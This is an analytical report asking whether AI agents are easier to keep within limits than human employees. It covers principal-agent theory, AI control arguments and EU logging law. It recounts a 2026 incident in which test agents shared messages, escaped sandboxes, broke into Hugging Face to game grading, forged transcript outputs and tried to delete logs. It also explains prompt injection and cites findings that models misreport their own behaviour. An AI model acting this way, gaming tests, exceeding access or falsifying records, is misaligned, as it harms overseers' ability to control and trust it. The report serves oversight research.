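# Are AI agents easier to keep within limits than human employees?

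## The claim, and what it means to keep a worker within limits

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials that let it act. A chatbot can draft an email to a supplier, but an agent can also send it, read the reply, check it against the order and pay the bill. In October 2024 Anthropic released a model that operates a computer. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, an agent that orders groceries and books flights through a web browser, and organisations have since given agents a good deal of work that employees used to do. Economists and lawyers use the term "principal" for the person or organisation that delegates a task and sets the limits. Every principal runs the risk that the worker, human or AI, will overstep those limits.

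Some writers hold that a company can keep an AI agent within tighter limits than a human employee. It can record every command the agent issues, go through a run again afterwards, cut off the agent's access in seconds and wipe its memory. The agent also has no debts, grudges or relatives. Others doubt that agents are easier to limit. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that the usual ways of governing people who act for us may fail with machines that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people mean different things by "within limits". A small example can distinguish these meanings.

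### One clerk, three limits

Suppose a clerk at a mid-sized company pays suppliers' invoices. She may pay any invoice of up to $5,000 without asking anyone, and larger ones go to her manager. When she leaves, the company gives her job to an AI agent with the same limit.

A company that sets the rule "may pay invoices of up to $5,000" is relying on three kinds of limit, which fail in different ways.

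An access limit restricts what a worker can do, and systems enforce it. Here the payment software rejects anything above $5,000. If it is configured properly, it applies the same check to the woman and the agent, however persuasive either is.

A conduct limit restricts what a worker may do with the access she has, and it depends on her own behaviour. The clerk should pay only for goods that arrived, and only once. She should not split a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500. The payment software will not stop her from breaking these rules, since each payment is under the ceiling. Conduct limits address a general problem that Tamar Frankel, a scholar of fiduciary law whom Kolt quotes, described in 1983. Someone who holds delegated power can use it for more purposes than she is allowed to.

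A damage limit bounds how much harm a breach does before someone notices and stops it. Suppose the worker starts paying fake invoices. In the worst case, where every payment is fraudulent and sits right at the ceiling, the loss is

*loss = ceiling × payments per hour × hours until someone stops it*

Suppose a human clerk makes ten payments an hour, each for $5,000, and her manager reconciles the accounts after every forty hours of work. The company can lose 5,000 × 10 × 40, or $2 million. An agent makes 600 such payments an hour, and an alert system catches it after one hour, so the company can lose 5,000 × 600 × 1, or $3 million. The possible loss is larger even though the company catches the agent forty times sooner. If the company runs ten copies of the agent and all of them go wrong together, it can lose $30 million.

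So an agent can be easier to bound on one limit but not on another. The agent and the employee have the same access limit, but the agent may have a looser damage limit. The arithmetic doesn't show which is more likely to pay a fake invoice.

Up to a point, a company can replace limits that depend on the worker's behaviour with limits that software enforces. It can cap total payments at $50,000 a day, which limits a day's loss however fast the worker is. It can also let the software pay only suppliers on an approved list, or only invoices that match a purchase order. But every rule also blocks some payments that the company wants made. A cap of $50,000 a day would limit the speed for which the company bought the agent. Blocking all of a clerk's payments would prevent every bad one, but the company would then have no reason to employ her. Kolt notes that in delegation generally, a principal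 can tighten control only so far before delegating becomes pointless.

### The employer's old problem

Economists study this trade-off under the name of principal-agent theory. "Agent" here means anyone who acts for somebody else, so the human clerk is an agent too. An English law lord complained in 1897 that no word was "more commonly and constantly abused". To avoid confusion, this report says "worker" when a point applies to either a person or an AI.

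Two kinds of ignorance make delegation risky. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the worker does. The manager sees that the clerk approved an invoice, but not whether she compared it with the delivery note or just clicked the button. With hidden information, the worker knows something the principal does not. The clerk may know that a supplier is her cousin's firm, or may have known at her job interview that she never really understood sales tax.

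Most of the difficulty arises because watching is expensive and the principal may not understand everything she sees. She often hires someone because she lacks the skill to do the work herself, which also makes it hard for her to check it. Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who built the theory, pointed out in the 1960s that a principal who picks an agent for specialised knowledge can never completely check the agent's performance.

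In 1976 Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the resulting losses a name, agency costs, and divided them into three parts:

*agency costs = monitoring costs + bonding costs + residual loss*

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends on watching and restricting the worker. Jensen and Meckling used the term broadly, to include budget rules and pay schemes as well as auditors' fees. Bonding costs are what the worker spends on giving guarantees. Clerks who handled money once had to post a bond, a sum the employer could keep if cash went missing, and a professional licence that the worker could lose gives a similar guarantee today. Residual loss is what the principal still loses, despite monitoring and bonding, because the worker's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

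A sensible principal spends on monitoring until another dollar spent would save less than a dollar, so some residual loss remains. "Easier to keep within limits" then means, fairly exactly, that the company gets the same residual loss for less spending on monitoring and bonding, or a smaller residual loss for the same spending. We can expect the two clerks to differ in both monitoring and bonding. Monitoring an AI agent is cheap, but the agent owns nothing it could pledge as a bond, so any guarantee has to come from the company that sells it.

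Employers have many ways to keep people within limits, which Kolt sorts by when they apply. Before and at hiring, employers check references, agree a contract and set a pay scheme. During the work, they supervise, review performance and carry out audits. Afterwards, a worker who breaks the rules may face dismissal, a lawsuit, the loss of a licence or sometimes prison, as well as the less formal penalty of a ruined reputation. Accounts departments also use the separation of duties, in which one person enters a new supplier and another pays it, so that a fraud needs two dishonest people.

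The law adds duties that the employer did not write down. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of the common law on the subject, an employee acting as her employer's agent must interpret instructions reasonably and infer what the employer wants. She owes the employer loyalty, must pass on facts she knows the employer would want, and in some circumstances must ask before acting. No employer could list every improper way to pay an invoice, and an employer of a person doesn't have to. Much of what keeps the clerk honest comes from outside the company, through ties of career, law, reputation, conscience and colleagues. These ties, her social embedding, hold her to rules or lead her to refuse an order. The AI agent that took over her job has the same ceiling but none of these ties.

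### What an AI agent is made of

Unlike a clerk, an AI agent is made up of several parts, and arguments about controlling it usually concern one part at a time.

The core of the agent is its model weights, billions of numbers set during training. They determine what text the model produces in response to other text, and in ordinary use of today's language models they do not change while the agent works. The working context is the text the model receives as input during a run: the company's instructions, the invoice, the results of earlier steps and the model's own previous output. Stored memory is information kept between runs, usually as notes or database entries (such as "supplier 114 tends to bill twice by mistake") that the surrounding software loads into the context when they are relevant.

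Tools are the functions that the agent can call, such as looking up a purchase order or sending a payment. Credentials are the passwords and keys that other systems use to identify the agent and determine what it is allowed to do. An instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own task and working context, and a company can run one instance or a thousand from the same weights. Most current models also write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes an action and may or may not reflect what causes it.

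Suppose an invoice for $4,200 arrives by email. Software adds it to an instance's working context, alongside the company's instructions. The model writes a few lines of chain of thought and then a request to look up the purchase order. The software runs the lookup and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes a request to pay. The software passes this request on with the agent's credentials, and the payment system checks that the amount is under the $5,000 limit and sends the money.

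The model only produces text, and it affects the world only through tools that somebody has connected. This makes its access easier to limit. A human clerk can telephone the bank, borrow a colleague's password or read what someone left on the printer. The agent can't do such things unless the company gives it the tools, so checks on those tools can cover far more of what it might do. But tools often allow more than they appear to. While a function that pays approved suppliers is narrow, a web browser or a command line allows many kinds of action, and credentials that open the payment system's settings let the agent change the payment ceiling itself.

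The same design is less reassuring for conduct limits, because the model receives both the rule "Never split an invoice" and the invoice itself as text in its working context. If a fraudster adds a line in tiny print saying that head office has approved all payments to this supplier, the model may act on it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads as if they came from its principal. People fall for forged letters from head office too, but the clerk can check a letter by other means, such as walking down the corridor to ask her manager, whose voice she knows.

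### Who says that agents are easier to bound

The idea is older than language models. In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that computers are more trusted than humans in one respect, since they do not embezzle, and that outside science fiction a computer does not go off on a frolic of its own. She was thinking of conventional programs, and Kolt, who cites her, notes that such remarks came decades before the present technology. More recent defenders of the idea rely less on the claim that machines don't misbehave and more on what owners can do to them.

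Quintin Pope, a machine-learning researcher, gave a full version of this argument in 2023. He sorted methods of control into three groups and compared people with AIs in each.

His first group is prompting, which means influencing what someone does through what they perceive. Between people this covers offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. With an AI, the controller decides everything the system receives, can try a thousand versions of a message without the AI remembering the earlier ones, and can lie to it without consequences. The second group is training, which means intervening on how someone learns. Parents and schools do this crudely, whereas a developer chooses all the training data and the exact reward for each action, and can then test the result in millions of situations. The third is direct intervention on cognition. For people, Pope lists little beyond getting somebody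 drunk to make them agreeable. An employer who put electrodes into an employee's brain to make him more devoted would go to jail, but researchers routinely do the equivalent to AIs.

Pope also expected control over AIs to improve much faster than control over people. Researchers can restore an AI to its exact starting state after each experiment, which nobody can do with a human subject. AIs are also cheap to study, they cannot sue, and a method that works on one copy works on all of them. Spending $50 million to make one person perfectly controllable would be a poor investment, but the same process for an AI would pay for itself immediately. Pope's claim was mostly about how control would improve, not how good it already was. He thought it plausible that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, was only roughly as controllable as a human.

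This argument is harder to apply to the payments clerk for two reasons. First, the methods of control that Pope describes belong mainly to the developer. A company that rents an agent writes its instructions and decides on its tools and credentials, but it normally cannot retrain the model as it likes or operate on its internals, so it has prompting and not much of the other two. Second, people other than the employer may be able to control the agent. Critics had pointed to jailbreaks, prompts by which users get a model to ignore its developer's rules, as evidence that AIs are hard to control. Pope replied that a jailbreak is itself a form of control, and that models tend to obey whichever technique someone applied most recently. That is a fair point about AIs, but an employer needs a clerk whom she can control and the sender of the invoice cannot. If the clerk obeys whoever pushed on it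 most recently, it offers her no conduct limit.

Pope himself saw the argument as a reason for worry. He thought easily controlled AI would let governments and rich companies buy loyal intelligence directly, which would concentrate power so much that societies might not recover.

Later in 2023 he and Nora Belrose, another machine-learning researcher, published an essay called "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Their central point is that people have access to a model's internals. In passages quoted by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that if we could observe and modify everything in a human brain, we could calculate which changes to the synapses would produce the behaviour we wanted. Since we cannot, we rely on role models, rewards and punishments, which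 work surprisingly well on most people and badly on some. With an AI, they argue, we can do the calculation. They also stress that experimenters can reset an AI's "memories" after every trial, which makes trials reproducible and stops the AI adapting to the people testing it.

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objected that having access to an AI's weights does not mean understanding them. Byrnes raised two other points that matter more for the workplace. First, the case for clean resets assumes that the AI does not learn by changing its weights as it works. People do learn that way, and future AIs might too, in which case an AI that had read the morning's news would no longer be quite the one the company tested. Second, even if an easy technical solution exists, people may not use it, because they are competing with each other or have convinced themselves that an ineffective safeguard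 works.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs. They think most discussion focuses on two extreme methods. One is to make the model so well behaved that it can make the safety decisions itself, but they doubt this will be enough. The other is to have a human approve every action. In most settings, either this becomes rubber-stamping or the firms that do it lose out to competitors that don't.

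Many ordinary engineering controls fall between the extremes. For the AI clerk, least privilege, a rule from computer security, would mean credentials that open only the payment queue. A circuit breaker would stop all payments once the hourly total passed a threshold. Monitoring would alert a person to odd payment patterns, and periodic audits would check how well the agent does its job overall. The company could also hold each payment for a day so that staff can reverse it. Almost all of these are access limits or damage limits, and few depend on what goes on inside the model. The argument is therefore stronger than Pope's for someone who only rents an agent. It does depend on the condition, stated in the essay, that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI.

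Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed part of their view. In the summer of 2026, it came out that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet during a test of their skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how the test was graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they argue that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. But they now write that control of AI agents "is not a solved problem", and that it will keep up with the agents' abilities only if companies invest in it. They ask for new research, usable tools built on existing research, and changes in how companies are run so that people use those tools. They also concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Byrnes had warned of something close to this, although he disagrees with them about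 much else.

They mostly keep the rest of the framework. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), they had argued for making society more resilient rather than imposing drastic government restrictions, which amounts to asking for damage limits on a national scale. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursively self-improving AI.

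In 2025 the claim was that a principal can control agents with existing methods. By September 2026 the claim was that a careful principal could do so, with the admission that some of the richest and best-informed principals in the world had not been careful. This change matters for the comparison with employees, because an employer who ticks off half the 2025 list has learned very little about whether her agent is kept within limits better than the clerk it replaced.

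### Kolt's case against

Kolt asks which of the employer's methods still work when the worker is an AI agent. He concludes that they might run into problems at all three stages.

Incentives go first, since bonuses and penalties have no obvious grip on something that does not want money. Kolt adds that they may be aimed at the wrong problem anyway. A dishonest clerk lacks the right motivation, whereas an AI agent often lacks competence: it meets a kind of invoice unlike anything in its training and handles it badly. No bonus fixes that. (Human clerks are incompetent too, and firms have never found a bonus that cures it in them either, so this is less of a contrast than it first appears.)

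AI agents can be hard to monitor. They may work too fast and in too many copies for people to follow, they may take steps that no human reviewer would think to check, and for some tasks nobody can easily say what good performance looks like. Kolt cites Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who remark that it is somewhat circular to ask humans to check systems built to outperform humans. A company can use other AI agents as monitors, but those agents are open to the same faults. Monitoring by itself also only finds breaches, so a company needs some other way to prevent or correct them.

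Limits also have to be enforced. A principal can end an agent's job, but this may be disruptive if much depends on the agent, and a capable enough agent might resist. It is not clear that fines, prison or disgrace would deter an agent.

Kolt also sees a loyalty problem that human employment does not have in the same form. Private companies build these agents, and an agent may serve its maker's interests, for example by passing on a user's data, without the user knowing there is a conflict. Delegation makes things worse. A manager would be surprised if a clerk hired assistants without telling her, but an agent can start further agents in an afternoon to help with its task, and it is unclear to whom those should report.

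The difficulty of saying what one wants underlies all this. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Kolt quotes, observes that an AI system will often set whatever you forgot to mention to an extreme value. If the AI clerk is told to clear the backlog by Friday, it may do so by approving every doubtful case. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a warning in 1960 that fits the damage limit almost exactly. He wrote that if we use a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that we cannot step in before it finishes, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

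Kolt's argument is a strong answer to the optimists on conduct limits. Ordinary employment relies heavily on the duties of loyalty and reasonable interpretation, and nobody has shown how to install them dependably in an agent. The argument is weaker on access limits, because Kolt looks mainly at how methods designed for people carry over to machines, and a payment system that refuses a $5,001 payment was not designed specifically for people. His framework also leaves little room for methods that work only on machines, such as restoring an agent to an earlier state. His conclusion that governing agents needs new technical and legal infrastructure is compatible with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor now recommend, and both sides want companies to be liable for what goes wrong.

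### The argument in premises

None of these writers makes the whole case for the agent in a single argument, but together they cite four advantages it has over an employee. The log makes hidden action harder. Replay and reset help a company find out what went wrong and undo changes in the agent. Revocation helps enforce the damage limit, and the absence of a private life is supposed to help enforce the conduct limit by removing the usual motives for fraud. These advantages establish the conclusion only if agents have no disadvantages that outweigh them, a fifth premise that defenders of the argument seldom state.

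1. **Logs.** A principal can keep an action log, a record of the commands, messages and tool calls an agent made and what came back, that is more complete than any record of an employee's work.
2. **Replay and reset.** A principal can go through an agent's past run again, either by playing back its record or by running the agent again from the same starting point. A principal can also return the agent to an earlier state by discarding its working context and stored memory. Nobody can do either with an employee.
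3. **Revocation.** A principal can withdraw an agent's credentials or stop its process at once, without notice or negotiation, and more completely than an employer can remove a person.
4. **No private life.** An agent has no life outside its work, and so lacks the debts, loyalties and ambitions that lead employees to break rules.
5. **No cancelling risks.** The new risks that an agent brings do not use up the gains from its logs, its replays and resets, its revocable access and its lack of a private life. These risks include reasoning that its principal cannot read, speed, the same fault in many copies, and the loss of the social embedding that restrains a person.

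*Conclusion:* an organisation can keep an AI agent within limits more easily than it can a human employee.

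## Complete action logs

An action log records what an agent did and what results it got. It is easy to keep because the software that carries out the agent's requests can store a copy of each request and its result, without separate monitoring equipment or reports from the agent.

People who call such a log "complete" may mean any of four things, and a company can easily have one or two of them without the rest:

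- Does the log record everything the agent did?
- Is the record true?
- Does anyone read it?
- Do they read it early enough to stop the harm?

### One payment, two records

Suppose the $4,200 invoice from before comes from supplier 114, which tends to bill twice by mistake, and the agent pays it. The table shows what the company can look up the next day, and what it could have looked up if the human clerk had paid the invoice instead.

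| Step | The agent's log | The company's records for the human clerk |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | The full text of the email and attachment, with the time | The email, in her inbox |
| The worker recalls that supplier 114 bills twice | The stored note, as the software loaded it into the working context | Nothing |
| The worker checks the purchase order | The lookup request and the order that came back | Perhaps an entry that she opened the order |
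| The worker checks for an earlier invoice | No entry, because the agent never searched | Nothing, whether or not she looked |
| The worker decides to pay | A few lines of chain of thought | Nothing, unless she wrote a note |
| The money goes out | The request, the amount, the credentials and the bank's confirmation | Her user name, the amount, the time and the bank's confirmation |

From the fourth row, a manager can establish in a minute that the agent had a note warning it about double billing but paid without searching for an earlier invoice. The human clerk's records look the same whether she searched a year of paper invoices or approved the payment without checking. The log lets the manager see much of this otherwise hidden action.

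A missing log entry is evidence that an agent didn't do something only if the log covers everything the agent does. If the agent has three narrow tools, the log has few gaps, because the software that runs the tools also records each use. But an agent with a command line can start a program that keeps running by itself, and the log may include the command but not everything the program does afterward.

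The log also tends to show little of what the people working with the agent do. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* points out that current logs typically hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. It argues that many serious failures arise instead from how people and the system divide the work, and from whether the person overseeing the system really does so. Suppose the agent sends a doubtful invoice to the manager, who approves it after two seconds. The log records her approval but not whether she read the invoice, so the company again has the problem of hidden action, this time with the manager.

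The accuracy of a log depends on who writes it. A bookkeeper who handles the cash and also keeps the cash book can steal and then write a false entry, which is one reason employers separate those duties. The surrounding software normally writes an agent's log, so the agent can't falsify it unless its tools can reach the machine that does the recording. An agent that can only look up orders and request payments has no such access, but one that can run any command on a computer might.

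### What an employer may record about a person

An employer could try to record the human clerk as thoroughly as an AI agent. Software that takes screenshots and counts keystrokes is easy to buy, but the law in Europe restricts its use.

The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Bucharest, had set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment. It recorded his messages for about a week in July 2007. When he insisted that he had used the account only for work, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and then dismissed him. The Romanian courts sided with the company, but the European court's Grand Chamber held by eleven votes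 to six that they had failed to protect his right to respect for his private life and correspondence. Although he knew about the ban, nobody had told him beforehand that the company might read his messages.

The judges did not forbid monitoring, but they told national courts to ask whether the employer gave notice, how much it recorded, whether it had a legitimate reason, whether something less intrusive would have worked, how the monitoring affected the employee and what safeguards the employee had. An employer can more easily justify recording that messages were sent than reading them.

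A reasonable suspicion of theft can also justify more intrusive monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019) the same court accepted that a supermarket could film its cashiers with hidden cameras, without telling them, after managers had noticed large losses.

So the clerk's employer may keep the payment system's own record of what she did, and can probably search her work email if it has warned her and has a good reason. It would struggle to justify constantly recording her screen in case it finds something wrong. American employers can monitor more, because federal law mostly lets them read messages on their own systems, although New York has required written notice of electronic monitoring since 2022.

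None of these rules protects the agent. Its owner can record every word it produces without notice, suspicion or a time limit, and this difference would remain even if monitoring people cost nothing. The difference isn't total, because the agent's log also contains personal data, such as a supplier's emails, the name of the warehouse worker who signed for a delivery and the manager's messages to the agent. European data protection law covers this data, so a company in Europe cannot simply keep the whole log forever.

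### What the EU requires AI systems to log

European law limits records about people, but the EU's AI Act requires them for some AI systems. *Article 12* requires systems in the Act's "high-risk" category to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it reaches the market, and let the company using it watch how it operates. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include details such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match.

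Companies that use high-risk systems must monitor them and keep the logs for at least six months, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The article's text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, limits the record-keeping duty to logs under the company's control and makes an exception where other laws, particularly data protection law, set a different rule.

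These duties do not apply yet. Many of them would have started on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. The National Law Review reports that stand-alone high-risk systems, including AI for employment decisions, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, has until 2 August 2028.

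An agent that pays suppliers' invoices doesn't clearly belong in any of these categories, so Article 12 may not require its owner to log anything. It probably would if the agent also sorted job applications. The article also covers only part of what makes a log useful. It requires recording, but it sets no deadline for anyone to read the record and doesn't address whether the system could alter it.

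### The break-in at Hugging Face

The largest test of agent logs so far was unplanned. It was the break-in that led Kapoor and Narayanan to admit they had expected too much of AI companies.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent received a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments without direct internet access, and turned off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure what the models could do. The agents could still fetch software packages from Artifactory, an internal store they all shared. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

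Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. On 8 July, some began leaving notes for one another in Artifactory. OpenAI had meant to isolate every agent, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board that resulted. In less than a week, these agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from the unsolved set.

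On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and it posted them to the board. The next day hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and turned their attention to Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the test was scored. About 700 took part in the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 server processes in Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

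### How much of it the logs contained

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits in late July and August, and focused on the events of 7 to 13 July. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data and could redact confidential details.

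By the end, the investigators had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a log of one agent's run, including its chain of thought. To find out how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that sent each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it could identify the likely agent but not the action, and it could not trace the last one at all. The investigators concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because an agent's environment had restarted or a transcript had broken off early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators worked them out from moments when an agent happened to check the time.

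Ninety per cent is a lot for an event that nobody planned to record, but it took three visits to reach it. Although OpenAI had most of the record all along, the roughly 285 transcripts it had selected for the first two visits turned out to cover only around 30% of the relevant activity.

Agents had inserted false tool outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts (over 7%), so the recorded result was not what the recorded command would have produced. All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and obvious once someone looked. But they discovered the falsification only on their third visit, and an earlier search for deception had missed it. They then looked for subtler or larger forgeries and found none, but noted that a good enough forgery might leave no trace in the transcript.

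Many agents also tried to delete or rewrite earlier entries. The investigators saw no successful edit of the source records up to 13 July, but they could not rule one out. The message board calls for some caution because by 19 July agents had gained far wider control of OpenAI's systems, including the cluster that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July.

The agents' motive for falsifying the record is a problem for anyone who relies on logs. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they assumed in their written reasoning that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts because they expected this check. OpenAI ran no such check. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce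 the flags, and they could have just submitted them. People respond to inspection in a similar way. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many invoices she checks may mark some as checked without checking them. But she can rarely alter what the bank's computer recorded, whereas some of these agents had found a way to do roughly that.

OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, gives a different account of the damage to the records. OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with outputs and message logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use some other record, or if OpenAI meant only the attempts to rewrite earlier entries, none of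 which the investigators saw succeed either. But OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, and the investigators had not seen its report before publication. Their finding that agents put false results into their transcripts is better supported than OpenAI's statement, because it rests on 96 specific transcripts.

### What it cost to read them

Three people could not have read those transcripts in six days. Many were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text, and a million of them is the length of several long novels. So the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of model time, or around $300 per transcript.

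An account of what may be several days' work by a suspected intruder is cheap at $300, which a forensic accountant might charge for an hour. Reading transcripts this way routinely would be expensive, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the transcripts of every ten thousand would cost $3 million to read at this rate. Routine monitoring should cost much less, since a monitor can check each transcript once for known signs of trouble, whereas the investigators ran a dozen separate searches over the whole set and followed up what they found.

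A harder problem was that the analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had withdrawn the internal research model behind the other 95%. The investigators caught their analysis agents overlooking a large amount of data in one case and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts in another. They also found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. For example, when one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous label, the analysis agent's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

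In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra said the researchers do not believe the model deceived them but have no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". An auditor would not normally let the department under investigation summarise its own books. Using another company's model would have eased the worry about deception, but it probably would not have prevented ordinary errors.

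### Ten weeks of warnings

Some people at OpenAI read parts of the record in time to act. OpenAI's chronology includes a note from 12 May in which an agent in training asked others for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents probing the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, and advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

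On 4 July the agents' traffic took Artifactory offline, and responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the system and blocked the route the agents had used. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and a day later the agents had a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The failure to act is more instructive for the comparison with employees. In June, two weeks before the breach, people looked at the right records and understood a fair amount of what they found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant. The company needed someone who understood the entries and had the authority and inclination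 to stop the run, which a fuller log would not have provided.

Only some of OpenAI's monitoring covered these agents. Ordinary security tools produced the alerts in June and July. OpenAI also had more thorough monitoring that checked agents' chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it had concentrated this on its internal coding agents rather than on research runs. It therefore paid less attention to the reasoning of the agents whose hacking safeguards were turned off.

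OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable because the agents discussed what they were doing so openly. But OpenAI is judging its own system, which it expanded after the incident, against an incident whose signs it already knew. The alert in June did reach people, and they let the run continue. A new rule addresses that failure more directly. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

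Outside pressure might not have helped much either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that European reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the work, which OpenAI used only internally.

Hugging Face had far less information, with none of the agents' transcripts or reasoning, only the traces they left in its own systems. But it used a language model to sort through its security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with first revealing the attack. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off, OpenAI found the first evidence that its agents might be responsible.

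Hugging Face's log was also useful afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that the company counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, noticed that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud systems ran in a mode that only simulates the action. This is evidence of some restraint that nobody could have inferred from the damage alone.

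### The same event with people

Suppose a company put 1,200 employees in separate rooms, but they found a way to pass notes and 700 of them went on to burgle another firm. Investigators would have emails, telephone records, door logs and interviews with suspects whose lawyers had told them to say little. They would not have nine-tenths of the conspirators' messages to one another, or each one's working notes. The agents' logs contained both, and three outsiders used them to reconstruct, often to the hour, which agents found the credentials, which joined the attack and when. The narrow claim that an employer can record agents more fully than people holds even in this bad case.

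However, 1,200 employees would probably not have kept the matter quiet for long. Some would have talked, and a few would have told their managers. Wijk and colleagues searched all their transcripts for agents that thought of alerting a human, and found between three and six, none of which did so. An employer learns some things without looking for them, because uneasy employees tell her what they have seen. If she uses agents instead, she may have to find that information in the log, and until someone looks there, she may know less than she would have known about people.

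The payments agent is a much easier case than the agents in ExploitGym. Its runs are short, it needs only a few narrow tools, and a sensible company keeps the recording software out of the agent's reach. The bank and the warehouse also keep records that the agent cannot touch, so ordinary software can compare every payment with an order, a delivery and any earlier invoice for the same goods. This check costs very little and doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's reasoning.

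Even a perfect log doesn't slow a fast agent down between checks, but a short hold on each payment would. Suppliers often wait thirty days for their money anyway, so the company can delay each payment until it has checked the log.

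## Whether an agent's reasons can be known

The log of the $4,200 payment shows that the agent had a note about supplier 114 and paid without searching for an earlier invoice, but not why it didn't search. Perhaps the note sat near the top of a very long working context and had little effect on what the model wrote next, in which case the company should expect the same mistake on busy days. Perhaps the model took the note into account but treated $4,200 as too small to check, in which case the mistake should recur only on small invoices. Or its training may have rewarded finishing quickly, so it skips checks whenever there is a queue. All three explanations fit the log, but they predict different mistakes and require different fixes.

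The manager would ask the human clerk for their reasons. She can ask the agent too, and may be able to read its chain of thought. A developer can also measure the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### The agent's own account

An agent's prediction of what it would do is a poor guide to its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 models behaved in nine evaluations, including whether they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, gamed a test or broke a policy. They then asked each model how often it would do these things in each situation. The correlation between its answers and its behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted behaviour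 about as well, at 0.28. The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answer more flattering. So a manager who asks an agent whether it would ever split an invoice will mostly get a flattering description of AI assistants in general.

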